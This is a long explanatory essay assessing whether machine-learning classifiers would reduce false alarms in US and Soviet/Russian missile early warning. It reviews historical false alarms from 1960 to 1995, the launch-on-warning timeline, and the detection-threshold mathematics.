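# Machine learning and false alarms in missile early warning

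## How missile warning works and what the argument for machine learning claims

Missile early warning means detecting an attack while the missiles are still in flight, early enough for a government to protect its leaders and decide how to respond. The United States and Russia do this with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines, and large ground radars, which detect the missiles themselves. In the United States, warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network through which the president learns of threats and sends orders to nuclear forces. According to some estimates in the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), that network includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

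Missile warning systems sometimes raise false alarms, which are warnings of an attack when there is none. Some officials and researchers argue that machine learning, in which software works out its own decision rule from labelled examples, would produce fewer false alarms than older software with hand-written rules, and so reduce the danger that a state fires nuclear weapons by mistake. Others expect it to make new kinds of errors that are harder to catch. Much of the disagreement is about where in the warning process an error arises.

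### From the plume to the president

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, set out a minute-by-minute schedule for an American response to Russian intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The schedule starts when the Russian missiles launch. Their warheads begin to arrive about half an hour later, and the schedule continues through the American strikes on Russia to the first bomber attacks, eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch.

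A ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first four to seven minutes of flight, and the exhaust plume is very hot. Six American satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System watch for these plumes from geostationary orbit, where each stays over one spot on Earth, according to the Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*. An expert quoted in the article says that these satellites and a network of smaller ones in lower orbits detect a launch within seconds, but Blair puts the first detection at one minute.

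A satellite records bright points against a background. An operator can learn very little from one point, so software on the ground joins points from successive looks into a track, an estimated path with an origin, a heading and a speed. If a second satellite watches the same plume from another angle, the software can fix the path in three dimensions. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, described the process in a 2011 instruction. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examined a redacted copy that his institute had obtained under freedom of information law. He warns that the procedures may have changed since 2011 but thinks the main design still holds. STRATCOM divided the work into detection (finding a launch against noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference), discrimination (deciding whether the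 launch threatens anyone the United States wants to protect) and notification (telling the command centres).

On Blair's schedule, crews in the warning centres then have about three minutes. By minute four, the teams at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace command, must report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. Hayes repeats a figure of six to 20 missiles for an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, so crews usually have to work out whose missile it is and where it is going. According to an undated Cold War article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the NORAD director would call the sensor sites directly while the Pentagon opened a "Missile Display Conference", a telephone conference among the command posts. The director then quickly told everyone on the line whether the launch was a threat. Most of these calls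 went no further. Hayes, drawing on a naval thesis of 1985, reports that routine conferences more than doubled between the late 1970s and the early 1980s and that conferences to evaluate a possible threat rose fourfold, yet only six events led to the more serious threat assessment conference.

If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minute four and minute nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach. STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options at about minute nine or ten. Ground radars do not detect the missiles until between minutes ten and fifteen, in mid-flight, because radar cannot see past the horizon and a missile from Russia has to climb a long way before it rises into view. In 2011 STRATCOM had these radars in Alaska, Greenland, Massachusetts, California and England, among other places.

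The radar check is called dual phenomenology, the requirement that two sensors working on different physical principles confirm an attack. Infrared sensors detect heat, and radars detect reflected radio waves. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a missile plume from orbit, but it gives a radar no echo from a body on a ballistic path. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describe analysts at NORAD who check each satellite alert against the radars, recalculate the trajectory, and stop the notification if they judge the alert mistaken. This check helps prevent false alarms, but its result arrives while the president is already deliberating. It is weaker for manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which radars detect even later.

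In Blair's timeline, the president gives an order at about minute 17. The order goes out between minutes 18 and 20, launch crews authenticate it by minute 22, and the American ICBMs leave their silos over the following five minutes. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30. The schedule leaves almost no room for delay. Firing nuclear weapons in reply to a warning, before any warhead has exploded, is called launch on warning. American officials call their version "launch under attack". The idea goes back to the late 1950s. According to the National Security Archive, the science adviser Jerome Wiesner observed in 1959 that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before it lost them, and the first large warning radars soon gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice.

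Estimates of the time left to the president differ. Hruby and Miller give about 15 minutes for an ICBM attack, which seems to cover all the time leaders have to act. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time crews need to establish that the attack is real and the time the launch itself takes, and arrives at two to three minutes at best. Blair's schedule agrees with Lewis in its slowest case, where the radars report at minute 15 and two minutes remain before the order. Lewis adds that nobody can countermand the order if the warning later proves false. A state willing to absorb the first explosions could wait for better evidence, but under launch on warning somebody has to identify a false alarm within a quarter of an hour.

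Other countries arrange the process differently. Hruby and Miller write that in Russia an automated warning goes straight to the leadership, while an operator on a separate channel can argue for blocking it. When they wrote, China relied entirely on ground-based sensors, although Russia had announced in 2019 that it was helping China build a warning system.

### Three meanings of "false alarm", and the missed attack

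People use "false alarm" for events at three stages of this process, which differ greatly in number and danger. The first is a raw detection, a bright point or radar echo that passes the sensor's test although no missile caused it. These detections come from clutter, the engineers' word for unwanted signals from clouds, sunlight, terrain, fires or aircraft. The second is a false track, which occurs when software joins several such detections into a moving object and shows it to an operator. The third and rarest is an alert that reaches leaders because crews accepted a false track, or received false data from another source, and passed on a warning. Hayes notes that no current public figures show how many events the American system detects and dismisses each day, so outsiders cannot work out how many false tracks occur for each alert that reaches leaders.

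A missed attack, the opposite error, is a real missile that the system rejects or fails to detect. Some missiles may escape the sensors entirely. Blair thinks that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines off the American coast would probably go undetected all the way to their targets. The system can also miss a missile because a rule is too strict. Suppose that software reports every point brighter than some limit. Large missiles burn brightly and most glints are faint, but a small or partly hidden plume can be dimmer than a strong glint. If engineers raise the limit to discard more glints, they also discard some dim missiles, and if they lower it to keep those missiles, they let more glints through. To reduce both errors at once, they need better evidence or a better way to interpret it.

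STRATCOM's planners knew this, and wrote in the 2011 instruction that each warning role has an adjustable relationship between accomplishing its mission and the rate of "anomalous" reports, the potential for which "can never be eliminated". They also chose different settings for different roles. Short-range missiles reach troops in the field within minutes, so commanders there adopted "assured" warning, which accepts more false reports in return for speed. In peacetime, operators in that system must take two separate actions to release a message, but a site commander may drop one of them in a crisis. For an attack on North America, the instruction instead requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes thinks this standard is likely to mislead because real-world information usually arrives degraded.

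Any proposal to cut false alarms has to account for the attacks it might miss. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors*, describe deterrence as requiring that authorised personnel can always detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and always launch one, and that unauthorised personnel never can. A warning system that discards doubtful signals too readily fails the first requirement, and a rival who learned of the blind spot could exploit it.

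### The argument in five premises

The case for machine learning in early warning comes down to five claims.

1. Dangerous false alarms arise mostly because sensors or software mistake harmless signals for missiles.
2. Learned classifiers, programs that derive their decision rule from labelled examples, separate harmless signals from missiles better than fixed thresholds, limits that engineers set in advance.
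3. They do so without missing a real attack.
4. Combining data from several sensors improves the result further.
5. Fewer false alarms make a mistaken launch less likely.

If all five claims are true, a state that adds learned classifiers to its warning system lowers its risk of starting a nuclear war by accident. Supporters mostly argue for the second and fourth and assume the others.

The claim about causes comes first because a classifier can only correct errors of classification. It would have been relevant in September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system classified sunlight on clouds as American missiles. It would do little about an alarm caused by human error or a failed computer part, unless someone had also trained software to recognise those causes. Nobody can promise that a statistical program will never miss an attack, so the reasonable version of the claim about missed attacks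 is that the new system misses no more of them than the old one did. The premise about sensor fusion, which means combining data or verdicts from several sensors, is the only one the argument could do without, though the benefit would then be smaller.

The phrase "false alarm" can mean two things, which hides a gap between the second premise and the fifth. Engineers who test a classifier count false detections or false tracks, but the danger of a mistaken launch comes from alerts that reach leaders. Suppose a warning centre receives a thousand false tracks, and its crews dismiss 999 and pass one up the chain of command. A classifier that removes the 500 easiest cases halves the false tracks and saves the crews a good deal of work. But the track they passed up was probably among the hardest to tell from an attack, so it may still get through. To establish the conclusion, supporters have to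 show that the classifier improves on the combined judgement of the existing software, the crews and the radars in the cases where these now fail.

Some supporters also argue that machine learning would save time. If software sorts signals faster than people can, leaders learn of an attack sooner and have longer to question the warning. This is a second argument for the fifth premise, and it could hold even if the classifier were no more accurate than the crews, as long as leaders used the extra minutes to check the warning.

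### Who makes the case and who doubts it

The best-known official endorsement comes from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on the technology. It issued its final report on 1 March 2021, according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). In the chapter on weapons, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners urged Washington to declare that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In a footnote to that recommendation, they added that AI should assist with early warning, launch detection and multi-sensor fusion, to check the detections of single sensors and "potentially eliminate false detections". This statement contains the argument's second and fourth premises, but the footnote offers no evidence for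 them. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, had gone further the year before. Hruby and Miller report that he told Congress in February 2020 that people should supervise the machine in missile detection and need not take each decision themselves, because the machine is faster.

China does not disclose how its warning system works, and in 2021 Hruby and Miller could report only "initial indications" that it might use machine learning for early warning, targeting and command. The studies they cite do find an interest in improving the system, but out of worry that China might miss an attack rather than concern about false alarms. Chinese analysts who reason this way also hope that software will read sensor data better, but they would put the third premise first, and they might use any gain in accuracy to catch more missiles instead of to report fewer false ones. A better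 classifier can do either, so a state that fears missing an attack could adopt one and still have as many false alarms as before.

Several arms control writers see benefits too, usually with conditions. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) and Cox and Williams (2021) among those who think AI can steady relations between nuclear powers, for instance through more accurate and timely warning. However, Hruby and Miller note that Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also expected states to prefer hand-written rules to machine learning in nuclear systems because the consequences of failure would be so severe, so it is unclear whether they support the second premise. Hruby and Miller argued in August 2021 that a well-trained system could beat people at telling missiles from other objects and noise, and that using AI with existing sensors is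 probably stabilising if states manage the risks. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Marion Messmer (2025) of Chatham House, a London policy institute, suggests that AI in warning systems could give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in November 2026, suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles and could spot the odd readings of a faulty sensor, and points to American work on reducing false tracks. Spotting faulty sensors would extend the remedy to alarms that begin with broken equipment. Agahi cautions that whether a launch is a threat depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

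Critics dispute different premises of the argument. Avin and Amadae, in a volume that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published in May 2019, treat machine learning as a source of nuclear risk in its own right. Schwartz and Horowitz name Chyba (2020), Johnson (2020) and Futter (2022) as writers who find the new technologies destabilising, for example because machines decide so fast that a conflict can escalate before people step in. That objection questions whether greater accuracy would make anyone safer, without disputing the classifier's accuracy. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, replies to the NSCAI footnote. He argues that even a classifier with good measured accuracy will sometimes err, and that one false report of an ICBM launch could bring on an unjustified nuclear strike. Data on real launches are scarce, people cannot easily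 follow how a neural network (a program built from many layers of simple adjustable units) reached its answer, and crews who check every answer properly may use up the time that the software saved. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, adds that current models can report missiles that are not there or overlook real ones, which casts doubt on both the second and third premises. Much of her evidence concerns large language models, and a classifier that sorts plumes from glints is a far narrower program. She allows for this difference, arguing that AI helps most where the task is narrow and other systems and human overseers back it up.

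## Causes of past false alarms

The first premise is that dangerous false alarms arise mostly because sensors or software mistake harmless signals for missiles. The public record allows only a rough test of this. The United States investigated its alarms of 1979 and 1980 in some detail and later declassified many of the papers. The Soviet record is much thinner. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no documents are available, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reported in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that some Russians denied that any false alarm had ever occurred.

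### Harmless signals mistaken for missiles

In the earliest well-known case, in October 1960, the new American warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Officers quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, more than a hundred times as long as an echo from a missile 3,000 kilometres away. But a radar that sends many pulses a second can match a late echo to the wrong pulse, which makes the Moon look like a much closer object. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes a related mistake in which a satellite's infrared sensor picked up a fire at a broken gas pipeline, and people on the ground believed that an enemy was jamming the sensor with a laser.

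On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the warning system reported it as a submarine-launched missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee, lists this among four occasions in 1979 and 1980 when officers convened a threat assessment conference, a call that brings in senior commanders. The Pentagon also telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain.

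The best-known false alarm, on 26 September 1983, arose from a design meant to prevent false detections. American satellites look down on the whole face of the Earth, where sunlit clouds and snow form part of the background. To avoid this background, Soviet engineers put their Oko ("Eye") satellites into long elliptical orbits that carried them high over northern Europe, where they viewed the American missile fields at the very edge of the Earth. A missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against black space. Sunlight reflected from clouds would have to pass through a long stretch of atmosphere to reach the satellite, and the air would absorb much of it.

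Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, the satellite on watch was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. Forden and colleagues calculated that the Sun was then directly beyond Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana as seen from the satellite, so sunlight crossed the missile field almost straight towards it. Clouds normally scatter light in every direction, but in this alignment they can act as mirrors and reflect a concentrated beam towards the satellite. If the clouds were also high, there was little air above them to absorb the light. In this reconstruction, the viewing angle meant to suppress reflected sunlight greatly increased it. The explanation is supported by the Soviet Union's apparent decision the next year to begin keeping a satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic, so that it always had a second view of the missile fields from an angle free of such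 reflections.

The software mistook light reflected off clouds for rocket plumes. As different clouds caught the light, it reported one launch, then a second, and eventually five. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, commanded the centre that had to validate satellite warnings before they went to the main warning command. After about five minutes, he decided the reports were probably false, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

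Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false was the small number of missiles. He had learned to expect a massive first strike, and he said later that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, with good reason. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department that wrote the system's algorithms, and notes that Oko had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Podvig reports that he looked for visual confirmation of the launches before he judged the alarm false. Physics Today adds that the ground radars, which Petrov trusted more, showed nothing. However, those radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of an attack that takes half an hour, so they would have shown nothing five minutes after a launch even if the attack had been real. The lack of radar detections could confirm his judgement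 later but can hardly have been the basis for it.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but Podvig writes that he told the higher command centre the alarm was false. Petrov remembered people calling him for more information, so the General Staff may have received the warning automatically.

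A better classifier could, in principle, have prevented all three radar and satellite alarms. Thule is the easiest case, since engineers can write a rule by hand that ignores echoes from the Moon. For the 1983 alarm, it depends on the classifier's training data. Oko had been in service for less than a year, and the alignment that caused the alarm may never have occurred in that time. Someone would have had to foresee such glints to include them in the data, and the designers who chose the grazing view had not.

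### Faults in the handling of data

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre showed a massive Soviet strike on the country's command posts and nuclear forces. Simulated attack data had entered the live system. Early press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats that explanation. The National Security Archive disputes it. By its account, software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers when its output somehow passed into the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

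The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Officers ended the alarm after checking the raw satellite data and contacting the radar sites, neither of which showed an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that NORAD needed three minutes to realise the error. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites an American diplomatic account that gives the time as under six minutes. Wright thinks low tension between the two countries also made people sceptical from the start.

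Better sensors would not have helped, because the sensors were working correctly. A classifier further along, where NORAD's computers assessed the incoming data, might even have strengthened the alarm, because a simulated attack is designed to look like a real one. Operators had seen false warnings before, but Wright says this one was unmistakably the pattern of an all-out strike. A program trained to recognise Soviet attacks would probably have identified it as one too.

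The failure of a 46-cent computer chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was in a communications multiplexer, the device that turned NORAD's assessment into messages, and when it failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of outgoing messages.

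Podvig reconstructed the sequence minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The fault first appeared on 28 May, when screens at two command posts showed 2,020 and 9,000 incoming missiles for a few seconds and nobody called a conference. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Two minutes after that, SAC ordered its bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28, and the crews shut their engines down, but at 2:31 the display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's screens began showing missiles at 2:37, and the duty officer there convened a missile display conference two minutes later. One display soon showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

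According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the Pentagon officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference at 2:49, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The senators explain this as a way of ending the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous and asks why the officers could not have ended the incident much earlier. SAC stood down at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false display. On 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, the error returned and SAC's crews started their engines again. That alarm lasted 17 minutes.

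The June 1980 alarm may also be the source of a famous story about the November 1979 alarm. Robert Gates, later secretary of defence, wrote that Brzezinski received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200, and was a minute away from telephoning the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979. But Forden writes that the November alarm began shortly before nine in the morning. Podvig connects the call with the alarm of 3 June 1980, which matches the hour and, roughly, the number of missiles.

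Some doubt remains about whether the chip caused the false alarms. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Podvig adds that a chip inserting 2s does not quite explain the 9,000 missiles of 28 May, or a display of six missiles on 6 June. Either way, the fault occurred after the stage where a classifier would operate. NORAD's computers had correctly found no missiles, and the multiplexer then corrupted that result when sending it out. A perfect classifier would have produced the same zeros, and the chip could still have turned them into 2s.

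### Real launches misread

In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that this was a normal place for such launches. But early in a flight, software can only estimate a "fan", the area where the missile might still come down, and one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. The sensors had identified the missiles correctly, but the estimate of where one of them was going was wrong. A program better at telling missiles from clutter would not have prevented the alarm, though one that predicts paths more accurately might have produced a smaller fan.

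On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles on a path that led away from Russia. Forden explains that Russian radar crews thought the flight resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, sent to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his nuclear briefcase, which connected him to his military advisers.

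Forden thinks the 1995 alarm over a Norwegian research rocket lasted less than ten minutes. Russia still had continuous satellite coverage of the American missile fields, so Yeltsin's screen must have shown that no large attack was under way. Better software might have distinguished the rocket's path from a Trident missile's sooner, but the radars had correctly detected a large rocket in flight. The radar data could not have settled the matter, but the launch notification that the scientists' side had issued beforehand would have.

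### The totals for 1977 to 1984

From 1977 through 1984, American early warning systems generated 20,784 false indications of missile attack, more than 5 percent of them serious enough to require a second look. This often-quoted statistic seems to support the premise much more strongly than a handful of cases can. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launch on warning, traces the figures to a 1986 issue of *The Defense Monitor*, published by the Center for Defense Information. The Center seems to have got its data from NORAD. A speaker named Wallace told Peace Magazine that the Center had "pried loose some numbers" there, and *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) also used false alarm data from NORAD.

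NORAD's total of 20,784 comes to about 2,600 a year, with at least 130 a year needing a second look. Hart and Goldwater give official counts for part of the same period. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 more to evaluate a possible threat to North America, about 5 percent as many. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 and 69. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, report between 43 and 255 conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, so they must be counting only the second kind. Most of the 20,784 therefore appear to have been routine conferences. Hart and Goldwater say that these dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, so "false indications of missile attack" is too strong a name for most of the total.

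The premise holds for routine conferences. All 3,703 of them in those 18 months followed either a physical event that a sensor detected or a change in a sensor's position or settings. Computers and communications equipment also produced false data on their own, but NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened only two or three times a year, and nobody kept records of it before June 1980.

Faulty data handling caused perhaps one event in a thousand overall, but it caused two of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. Those two alarms also showed by far the largest apparent attacks. Of the other two conferences, one was caused by a radar that misread a harmless object and the other by a real launch.

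### Sorting the alarms by cause

| Alarm | Cause | How people caught it, and how soon | Would a better classifier at the sensor have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, Thule, 1960 | Harmless signal mistaken for a missile | Officers quickly recognised the error | Yes, and so would a simple hand-written rule |
| Rocket body, Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Harmless signal mistaken for a missile | Threat assessment conference | Probably |
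| Sunlight on clouds, Soviet Union, 1983 | Harmless signal mistaken for a missile | Petrov's judgement, after about five minutes | Yes, if its designers had foreseen such glints |
| Simulated attack, November 1979 | Fault in data handling | Raw satellite and radar data showed no attack; three to six minutes | No |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Fault in data handling | Sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense; officers doubted it within minutes, but the alerts lasted 33 and 17 minutes | No |
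| Soviet training launch, March 1980 | Real launch misread | Threat assessment conference | No, but better prediction of the path might have |
| Norwegian research rocket, 1995 | Real launch misread | Russian satellites showed no attack; probably under ten minutes | Perhaps, but the launch notice was better evidence |

Only three of the seven alarms fit the premise as it stands. A supporter could fairly widen it to cover any harmless event mistaken for an attack, which would add the two real launches and raise the count to five. But the classifier would then have the harder task of judging where a missile is going or what a rocket is for, and one that rejects clutter well may do neither well. Seven cases are also too few to draw firm conclusions from the proportions. Alarms from 1979 and 1980 dominate the list partly because the Senate investigated them, and the National Security Archive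 cites Blair's view that American warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures.

### Whether learning systems could catch the other faults

Agahi thinks a program for spotting faulty sensors would be especially useful because technical failures have caused several past alarms. Supporters say the same idea extends to contradictory data anywhere in the system, so it could also help with alarms that did not begin at a sensor.

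The false alarms of June 1980 are the best case for using machine learning to check warnings, but the necessary checks do not require it. Everything that made the officers doubt the warning was a mismatch that an ordinary program could check: the display showed missiles that the sensors had not detected, the missile counts jumped about, and the command posts disagreed. After the alarms, NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages, removed missile counts from its line-check messages, and added error-checking codes. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 review by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, concluded that the changes to messages and error checking should prevent similar alerts.

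Learning systems might handle unforeseen faults better than software with hand-written rules. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that such software often performs poorly in novel situations, and the exact failure of November 1979 was certainly novel. Whether a learning system would have caught it depends on where it got its data. The simulated attack was internally consistent, so a program that received only the display data would have found nothing odd. A program with its own connection to the satellites and radars would have detected at once that they were reporting no attack, but so would a simple comparison of the display with the sensors.

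*A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* instead proposes permanently labelling exercise data and giving training software only limited, temporary access that by default cannot authorise real operations. The article also describes how AI could make the old mistake easier to repeat. One program might summarise an invented missile strike, another turn the summary into a briefing, and a third use the briefing to recommend a response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer sees three reports that agree only because they are all based on the same invented strike.

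The reply therefore supports only a weaker version of the premise, that some kind of software could have detected most of the errors behind past alarms. This is probably true, but it doesn't support the rest of the argument in the same way. A fault monitor and a missile classifier are different programs, and a good record at separating missile plumes from clouds is not evidence that software can detect a failing circuit.

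Even a correct report of a fault might not calm anyone in a crisis. According to Barrett and colleagues, who draw on Blair's research, NORAD worried that saboteurs might cause an unexplained sensor failure, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated the loss of a sensor as a positive sign of attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry about June 1980, when officers dealt well with false data. They asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack if an enemy had first fed stray data into the system. A monitor that accustomed crews to dismissing contradictory data would make that deception easier.

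## Fixed thresholds and learned classifiers

The second premise is that, for alarms that start at a sensor, learned classifiers separate harmless signals from missiles better than fixed thresholds do. The mathematics of detection, which is older than machine learning, describes fairly exactly when this can be true.

### What a threshold does

The best public description of a threshold in a working system concerns the Defense Support Program (DSP), the American warning satellites that came before the Space-Based Infrared System. Forden and colleagues write that a DSP satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of about 6,000 infrared detectors across the face of the Earth. Each detector records the light from a square roughly one kilometre across. A digital filter removes the part of the signal that varies slowly across the scene, and the satellite compares the remainder with a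 threshold that engineers set beforehand. It sends everything above the threshold to the ground station, whether the signal came from a rocket or a cloud.

Reflected sunlight can be as bright as a rocket to a satellite because these squares are so large. Up close, a rocket plume outshines everything around it. But a detector in orbit adds up all the sunlight reflected from a quarter of a square kilometre or more, as Forden explains in Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), a series of blog posts on American warning satellites. Engineers reduce this problem mainly by choosing which wavelengths to detect. Water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust glow strongly near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, and the same gases in the atmosphere absorb light there. Sunlight reflected off a low cloud crosses the absorbing air twice, so little of it reaches the satellite.

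This defence delays detection, because the air also hides the missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, about a minute into its flight. Jeffrey, Albright and colleagues describe the compromise in *MSTI-3 Background Data-Collection Experiments*, their plan for a satellite mission to measure the infrared background. A sensor has to look deep enough into the atmosphere to detect the missile in time, but if it looks too deep, clouds and the ground cause too many false detections. The narrowest filter they planned for the carbon dioxide band would see down only to about 20 kilometres, above nearly all clouds. It would also lose part of the plume's light, and it could not follow a short-range missile below that height.

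Engineers then have to decide where to set the threshold. Jeffrey and colleagues assumed that the threshold on an operational sensor would be two to three times below the dimmest target it had to catch. Large rockets exceed the threshold easily. Forden estimated from pictures of two American space launches that the signal was at least several hundred times the noise. But a plume's brightness changes with altitude. At low altitude, unburnt fuel burns in the surrounding air, and the plume is brightest at about 20 kilometres. It dims sharply between roughly 40 and 90 kilometres, then brightens again, so a smaller missile may exceed the threshold easily at one height and fall below it at another.

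A DSP satellite discards any signal below its threshold and sends only the rest to the ground. A classifier on the ground can therefore remove false detections but cannot recover a missile plume that the satellite discarded. To catch more missiles, engineers would have to lower the threshold and rely on the classifier to remove the extra clutter. According to Forden and colleagues, Russia appears to process nearly all its data on the ground, which gives it a detailed record of the background that DSP discards.

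### Thresholds that follow the background

A fixed threshold suits only one level of background noise. In a simple radar receiver, the power of random noise usually follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it exceeds a threshold T is e^(−T/N), where N is the average noise power. A threshold of 13.8 times the average gives one false detection in a million looks. If rain doubles the average and the threshold stays the same, the rate rises to one in a thousand.

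Radar engineers solved this problem with constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection. The receiver sorts echoes into cells by distance. To test one cell, it averages the power in the cells on either side, leaving out the closest neighbours in case the target's echo has spilled into them. It then multiplies that average by a fixed factor to set the threshold. When rain strengthens all the echoes, the threshold rises with them. *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (Diskin, Okun and Wiesel, 2022) defines the goal as a false alarm probability that stays the same whatever the unknown properties of the background.

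The method loses some sensitivity because it estimates the true level from a limited number of noisy cells. With 16 reference cells, the factor for one false detection in a million is about 22 instead of 13.8. The method also fails at boundaries. If the cell under test lies just inside the edge of a rainstorm, half its reference cells lie in clear air, so the threshold is too low and the rain may cross it. Two missiles flying close together raise each other's thresholds, so one or both may go undetected.

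### The detection curve and the best rule

At any given threshold, a detector has a detection rate, which is the share of real targets it reports, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events it reports as targets. "False alarm" here means a false detection or false track, long before any alert to leaders. Plotting the two rates against each other for every possible threshold produces a curve that summarizes the detector's performance.

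Suppose a sensor gives each event a score. Clutter scores average 0 and launch scores average 4, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 catches 84 percent of launches and lets through 0.13 percent of clutter. A threshold of 2 catches 97.7 percent of launches and lets through 2.3 percent of clutter. Catching 99 percent of launches requires a threshold of 1.67, which raises the false alarm rate to about 4.7 percent. Catching 99.9 percent would raise it to 18 percent. The American military makes the same kind of tradeoff when it accepts more false reports to warn troops in the field faster.

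Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen launch scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of clutter. In this example the area is 99.8 percent, yet the detector passes nearly one clutter event in twenty at the setting that catches 99 percent of launches. For missile warning, the false alarm rate at the detection rate the mission needs is much more informative than the area.

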